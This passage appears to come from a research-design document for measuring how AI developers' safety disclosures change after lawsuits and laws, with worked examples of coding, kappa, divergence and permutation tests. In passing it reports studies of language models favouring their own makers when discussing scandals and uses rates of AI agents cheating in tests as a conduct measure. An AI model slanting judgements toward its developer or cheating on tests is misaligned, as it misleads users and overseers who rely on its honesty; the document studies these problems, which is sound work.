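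The team must next decide which sentences to include. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) used a keyword search to reduce about 22.9 million sentences from large American companies' filings to 26,279 passages about AI. AI developers mention AI on nearly every page, so the same search would exclude almost nothing. The team should instead search for words about danger and precaution, such as "risk", "misuse", "safeguard" and "threshold". A language model would then read each matching sentence with the sentences on either side. It would keep the match only if it described a danger, a precaution, a promise or a position on regulation, which would exclude irrelevant matches such as "safe harbour".

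Karasan tested the search by planting sentences that contained the listed words. This shows whether the search finds those words, but not how many relevant passages use different words. To estimate that number, people need to read a random sample of the rejected sentences. Even a low error rate can mean many missed sentences. If the search keeps 10,000 sentences and rejects 190,000, and 1% of the rejected ones are about safety, it has missed 1,900.

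Documents without any safety sentences must stay in the corpus, or a company that stopped discussing safety would disappear from the data and the change would be missed. Duplicates should be removed. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) included 1,561 annual-report documents from only 884 British companies for 2025, partly because some companies file one report in several formats. The duplication hardly affected its main percentages for that year, but with only eight developers, a duplicated prospectus could outweigh many months of blog posts.

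### Step 2: coding each sentence

Each safety sentence would receive five labels. The table applies them to two invented sentences.

| Label | Question for the coder | "We will publish test results within 30 days of every model's release." | "Advanced AI could cause serious harm if people misuse it." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Danger, precaution, promise or position on regulation? | Promise | Danger |
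| Risk type | Which of the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven broad domains? | None named | Malicious use |
| Specificity | Does it name an action, threshold, date or party that an outsider could check? | Yes | No |
| Certainty | Firm or hedged? | Firm | Hedged |
| Responsibility | Who is supposed to prevent the harm or answer for it? | The company | Users |

The certainty label would record changes such as when xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its safety framework. The specificity label needs the most careful definition, because a number alone, such as the 20% in OpenAI's computing pledge, doesn't make a statement checkable.

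Researchers often skip such definitions. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. In 29 of the tasks the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and in eight they reported no check of the model's output. A definition helps people check the labels even if it doesn't improve them. The review cites research in which adding detailed definitions to the instructions sometimes made a model less accurate, so the team should test several versions of its instructions.

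Jaworski and Sutton's three-level scale for rating passages about AI risk is a useful starting point for measuring specificity. The lowest level was boilerplate that could appear in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". Passages on the middle level identified a particular area of risk. Those on the highest level also described, with concrete details, how the harm could arise and what the company was doing about it. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% counted as substantive.

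The figure is low partly because they scored whole reports. They gave each report the level that most of its passages had, so a report with three substantive passages and four boilerplate ones counted as boilerplate. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) had a similar problem with 828 American companies' climate reports. It called a report specific if more than 40% of its relevant paragraphs were. A company could fall from 80% to 41% without losing that label, then lose it by slipping to 39%, so a study of change should keep the percentages.

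### Checking the model against people

The usual first check is the share of sentences on which a person and the model agree. That share can be high even if the model is useless. Suppose a person reads 100 sentences and finds 10 specific. A model that calls every sentence vague agrees with the person on 90 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

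Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of sentences on which the two coders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the model that labels everything vague, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second model labels 10 sentences specific, as the person does, but only five are the same ones. The two agree on those five and on 85 vague sentences, which is again 90%. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, which most researchers would consider mediocre.

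Two people should code a sample independently before the model does, because if people can't agree on a label, there is no correct answer for the model to match. A kappa of 0.7 would be a reasonable minimum, and the team could merge or drop categories that score lower. The coders should not see the model's answers first. Jaworski and Sutton used one annotator and then reviewed each disagreement while looking at the model's label, which probably made the model look more accurate than it was.

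Researchers should check every rare label by hand. In Jaworski and Sutton's test set, the model labeled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. Admissions of past incidents are among the most informative sentences a developer can publish, and they are rare enough for people to read every one.

Kappa doesn't show which way a model errs. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on Twitter posts. One missed 31.6% of the hateful posts in a sample and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors happened to cancel out, so its estimate that 43.0% of the posts were hate speech was exactly right.

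These errors would not cancel out in a study of change. A model with those error rates catches 68.4% of the sentences it should and wrongly marks 23.9% of the rest, so the measured change would be only 44.5% of the true change, the difference between the two rates. A real fall of 7 points in specificity would look like a fall of about 3. All three of Kotte's models also labelled many strong opinions on abortion as neutral, and a model coding firm and hedged statements could make similar mistakes. Larger current models make fewer mistakes, but the team should still report both error rates for each channel and period, because a model that errs more on legal prose than on blog posts could create a false difference between channels.

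The human sample can also correct the model's totals:

corrected share = model's share in all sentences + (human share − model's share in the sample).

Suppose the model labels 25% of all sentences as specific. In a random sample, people label 28% as specific and the model labels 24%. The corrected share is 25 + (28 − 24) = 29%. Karasan used a more elaborate version with 1,000 checked passages. But an AI-assisted review had changed some of the human labels on 68 of the first 200, which makes those labels less useful as an independent standard. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes related corrections for regressions and finds that it can help to keep the model's probability for each label, since a label chosen at 55% confidence carries less information than one chosen at 95%.

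### The temptation to keep trying

A researcher who dislikes a result can reword the prompt and run the model again. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

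Honest researchers using the labels also reached an incorrect conclusion in about 31% of cases with the best models and half with the smallest. Baumann and colleagues tested models that are now out of date, and stronger ones should do better. But the team found some wrong conclusions even where the labels were highly accurate, and the risk was greatest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where most results from a study of eight companies will fall.

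A sample of human labels protected best against false positives, and as few as 100 did better than a far larger number of uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply adding the human labels to the model's. The team should therefore publish its events, codebook, models and instructions before it codes anything, then report the results of every combination it tried.

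### When a model codes its own maker

Most of the best language models come from the companies being studied. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On its scale, 0 means that a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 means that it is always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The paper found no bias towards their makers in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

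Coding with fixed definitions leaves less room for favouritism than an open discussion of a scandal. Other evidence on the bias is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested forecasts about AI progress and found that two GPT models did not favour OpenAI and that a Gemini model was slightly harder on Google. The bias also seems to depend on what the model is told. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity the researchers had given them, even when that identity was false. Finke and Casper used models from the same companies to grade the answers, without telling them which model had written each one, and found no bias in the grades.

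The easiest safeguard against a model favouring its own developer is to replace the names of companies, products and executives with neutral labels before coding. This won't always work, because a model may recognise a well-known policy from its wording. The team should also have models from at least three developers code the same sentences. Suppose Anthropic's model codes 36% of Anthropic's sentences as specific and Google's model codes 31%. On OpenAI's text, the figures are 30% and 29%. The gap between the two models is 5 points on Anthropic's text and 1 point on OpenAI's, which leaves 4 points of apparent favouritism.

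A steady bias of 4 points in the model's coding would distort a ranking of the companies, but it would largely cancel out when the team compares one company before and after a lawsuit. It would not cancel out if the team switched to a newer model halfway through, so the team should use one fixed version to code the documents from every year.

### Step 3: the measures

The first measure is the number of safety terms per 10,000 words, and the second is specificity, the share of safety statements that an outsider could check.

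Specificity can fall in two ways, which Karasan calls dilution and displacement. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 statements were specific. With dilution, it might now have 44 specific statements out of 200. Specificity has fallen from 30% to 22%, but outsiders can check 14 more statements than before. With displacement, it might have 22 out of 100, which is also 22%, but outsiders can check eight fewer. Displacement is the pattern one would expect if lawyers were deleting risky claims.

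In Karasan's data, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent in filings between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI the company was already using became 3.3 times as frequent. The share of AI passages describing AI already in use fell from about 26% to 13%, even though companies were reporting more actual use. The team should therefore report the number of specific statements per 10,000 words alongside the percentage.

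The third measure compares the dangers a company discusses in two channels. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two channels divide their attention among risks in the same way and 1 if they have no risks in common. Let *p* be a risk's share of the safety sentences in one channel, *q* its share in the other, and *m* the average of the two. Then, adding up over all the risks,

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*m*).

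The table gives an example with three risks.

| Risk | Blog posts (*p*) | Filing (*q*) | Average (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Misuse by criminals | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Harm to ordinary users | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The first sum is 0.168 and the second 0.192, so the divergence is about 0.18. If, after a lawsuit, the filing stays the same but the safety sentences in the blog posts shift to 30% about catastrophe, 30% about misuse and 40% about ordinary users, the divergence falls to about 0.05. The divergence would be the same whether the company had become franker with its customers or had stopped warning them about catastrophe, so the team also has to publish the share of sentences on each topic.

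Small samples make the divergence look larger than it is. Even if a company treated both channels identically, two random sets of 50 sentences would show an average divergence of about 0.04 by chance when sorted into seven risk domains. With the repository's 24 detailed types, which Allmendinger and colleagues used for a much larger set of filings, the chance divergence would be roughly 0.17, almost as large as the gap in the example. This is the main reason to use the seven domains. The team can estimate the chance level for each company by repeatedly shuffling sentences between its two channels and recalculating the divergence.

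### Step 4: does pressure change the language?

A company's wording may change after a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. Difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting the change at companies that were not sued.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sued companies | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Other companies | 28% | 27% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −7 points |

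The estimate is −7 points. With several companies and quarters, the same calculation becomes a regression:

specificity<sub>it</sub> = company<sub>i</sub> + quarter<sub>t</sub> + β × pressure<sub>it</sub> + error<sub>it</sub>.

The company term accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as one company's habit of writing technical posts. The quarter term accounts for changes that affect every company equally. Pressure is 1 for a sued company from the date of the suit and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimate of −7.

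The calculation assumes that without the lawsuit, the sued companies would have changed as much as the others did. The team can't test this directly, but it can compare the two groups in the quarters before the lawsuit. If specificity at the sued companies had already been falling by 2 points a quarter while the others held steady, the lawsuit would explain much less of the decline.

This method works well for lawsuits because they usually name particular companies. A law such as California's SB 53 covers most leading developers from the same day, which leaves few unaffected companies to compare them with. The team could compare developers above and below the law's $500 million revenue threshold, but it would have to add smaller developers to the corpus.

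### The limit of eight companies

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when only two companies are sued, so the team uses a permutation test. The team recalculates the estimate for every possible pair of companies, as if that pair had been sued, then checks how unusual the actual estimate would be if the suits had fallen on companies at random. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) develops a test of this kind.

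Eight companies form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. The one-sided p-value is the share of these pairs whose result is at least as negative as the real pair's. That share includes the real pair itself, so the smallest possible value is 1/28, or about 0.036. The result can therefore pass the usual 0.05 threshold only if the real pair has the most negative result of the 28. The next table shows two cases with the same estimate.

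| Changes at the two sued companies | Changes at the other six | Estimate | Rank among 28 pairs | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9, −7 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0 | −7 | First | 0.036 |
| −9, −7 | −8, 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 | −7 | Second | 0.071 |

In the second case, the language of one company that nobody sued also became much vaguer, and that is enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A researcher who had not predicted the direction of the change would normally double these p-values, and then even the first case would not be significant.

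Adding companies would raise the number of possible pairs, but adding quarters of data would not. With 12 companies, two of them sued, there are 66 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.015. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes shuffling the time periods as well as the companies, which gives many more comparisons. But a company's wording in one quarter resembles its wording in the next, so these extra comparisons would add less information than their number suggests.

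The test also assumes that any pair of companies could just as easily have been sued. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that permutation tests need stronger assumptions than other methods about who receives the treatment. Plaintiffs don't choose defendants at random, and OpenAI attracts suits partly because so many people use ChatGPT. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the tests also perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. The p-value is only a rough guide, so the results should also show the change at each of the eight companies.

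Coding errors add further uncertainty. The estimate uses four groups of sentences, from the sued companies and the others, before and after the suit. Suppose the model and the human coders disagree on 10% of sentences, which at this level of specificity means a kappa of about 0.75. To keep the standard error from the correction to 2.5 points, people would have to code about 640 sentences from each group, or 2,560 in all. At a minute per sentence, that is about 43 hours for each coder. With a kappa of 0.9, roughly what Allmendinger and colleagues achieved, about 1,000 sentences in all would be enough. Without a model, people would have to code about 5,000.

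### Step 5: does the language predict conduct?

The second regression looks forward in time:

conduct<sub>i,t+1</sub> = *a* + *b* × specificity<sub>it</sub> + *c* × pressure<sub>it</sub> + *d* × conduct<sub>it</sub> + error.

The measure of conduct has to come from outside the company's own text, for example from outsiders' tests of how often AI agents cheat. The equation includes pressure because a lawsuit could make a company both write more precisely and behave better, even if its wording and conduct were otherwise unconnected.

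Suppose sued companies have an average specificity of 35% and their agents cheat in 6% of test runs the next year, while the averages at other companies are 20% and 12%. Between the two groups, 15 more points of specificity go with 6 fewer points of cheating. But if agents from the more specific companies within each group cheat just as often as agents from the vaguer ones, *b* is 0, and an outsider who knows whether a company has been sued learns nothing more from its specificity. If *b* is −0.2, 10 more points of specificity go with 2 fewer points of cheating among companies under similar pressure. The team should count only pressure that came before the language, because a later lawsuit may be a result of the conduct.

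The equation includes earlier conduct because a company whose agents rarely cheat this year will probably do well next year too, and may describe its tests precisely because they went well. With earlier conduct included, *b* shows whether the wording adds anything to what outsiders could already observe. The team should also run the regression without earlier conduct, since an outsider without test results may still find the wording useful.

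In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues tested whether vague climate commitments were linked to pressure on companies as well as to their conduct. Companies with more bad environmental news in a year made vaguer commitments that year, and vague commitments also preceded more bad news. Vague commitments were linked to growth in total emissions from 2017 to 2020, but not over the full 2010 to 2020 period. Wording may have become more informative as investors paid more attention to the climate, or the later result may be partly due to chance. Either way, a team studying AI developers should choose its period before seeing the results.

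A general measure of talk also can't show that a company broke a promise. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) makes this point about companies that talk a great deal about the climate while their emissions rise. This pattern can identify companies that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure how far a company is from fulfilling a particular promise. The team should therefore also list every promise that has a date or threshold and record whether the company kept it, broke it, withdrew it before it fell due or left too little evidence to tell.

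With one observation for each of eight companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level. Several years of data would help only a little, because one company's results in different years are not independent. This step is the weakest part of the design, and a null result would be only weak evidence that no relationship exists.

### What could mislead the team

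When an event affects every developer, the quarter term removes its effect only if it affects them all equally. The Hugging Face hack in the summer of 2026 plainly mattered more to OpenAI than to Mistral. Florida sued OpenAI a few weeks before news of the hack broke, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of the lawsuit and the hack. The team could narrow the window to the weeks between them, but it would then have few posts to code. It could also code posts about user safety separately from posts about hacking, since Florida's suit mainly concerned user safety.

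A lawsuit can also change the language of companies that weren't sued, as the Exxon Valdez spill seems to have changed the language of other oil companies. In the example above, specificity at the other companies fell by 1 point. If they became vaguer because they feared being sued next, the full effect on the sued companies was −8 points, not −7. A large enough reaction among competitors could hide the effect.

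Companies may also act before an event. SB 53 was public for months before it took effect, and a developer could have rewritten its claims while the bill was in committee. The "before" period would then contain some of the effect. The team should record when each bill was introduced, passed and signed, and when it took effect, and check for changes around each date. Lawsuits are harder for outsiders to foresee, but a plaintiff's lawyer often writes to the company before suing.

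Lawyers and communications staff write much of what companies publish, and their involvement probably increases after a suit. Vaguer language might then reflect only a change of author. This hardly matters for testing whether pressure changes language, since bringing in lawyers is one way it does so, but it matters to anyone trying to infer what the company's engineers believe. Language models now help write company text too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) reports a sharp rise in AI-modified text in corporate press releases from early 2023. AI developers have good reason to use their own models for such work, and a new model may use different words. This would affect counts of single words more than judgements about whether a claim is checkable.

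A company's average can shift when it starts publishing a new kind of document, even if the way it writes hasn't changed. Suppose 40% of the safety statements in a company's blog are specific, compared with 10% in its first prospectus. If the two contain the same number of statements, the company's average drops to 25% on the day the prospectus appears. Comparing blog posts only with blog posts avoids this. Karasan checked for a similar problem by holding the mix of industries and filing types constant, and the share of passages about actual use still fell by 13.4 points, slightly more than in the raw figures.

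Finally, companies may adapt their writing to the measure. In 2011 two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and investors' software began to use it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies whose filings had many machine readers then reduced the negative tone that such software would detect. If journalists began to rank AI developers by specificity, companies could fill their posts with unimportant dates and figures. Text from before the study's publication avoids this problem if the team uses archived copies. For later years, human readers should also judge whether each checkable detail concerns a serious risk, and the team could keep some of its scoring rules private until it has collected the text.

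### Reading the results

No single measure would identify the reason for a shift, but a combination of measures could favour one explanation over another. The table applies only if the shifts are large enough to stand out among eight companies. Where it lists no change, the team would need estimates precise enough to rule out a large change.

| Language after a pressure event | Later conduct | Account it would support |
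|---|---|---|
| Sued companies make fewer specific claims per 10,000 words, whatever their earlier test results | No change | Legal caution |
| Specific claims disappear mainly at companies that did badly in outsiders' tests | Companies that still make specific claims behave better | Penalties for false claims make the remaining claims informative |
| Sued companies add policies and promises that resemble their competitors' | No change, and the company resists inspection | Decoupling |
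| Sued companies make promises that go beyond their current practice | Moves towards the promises within two years | Aspirational talk |
| All companies change at about the same time, sued or not | Changes at all of them | A response to shared news or new evidence |
| Blog posts change but filings do not, so the divergence between them rises or falls | No clear prediction | Tailoring to the audience |
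| No company changes | Earlier language predicts it | Stable and informative language |
| No company changes | Earlier language does not predict it | Boilerplate |
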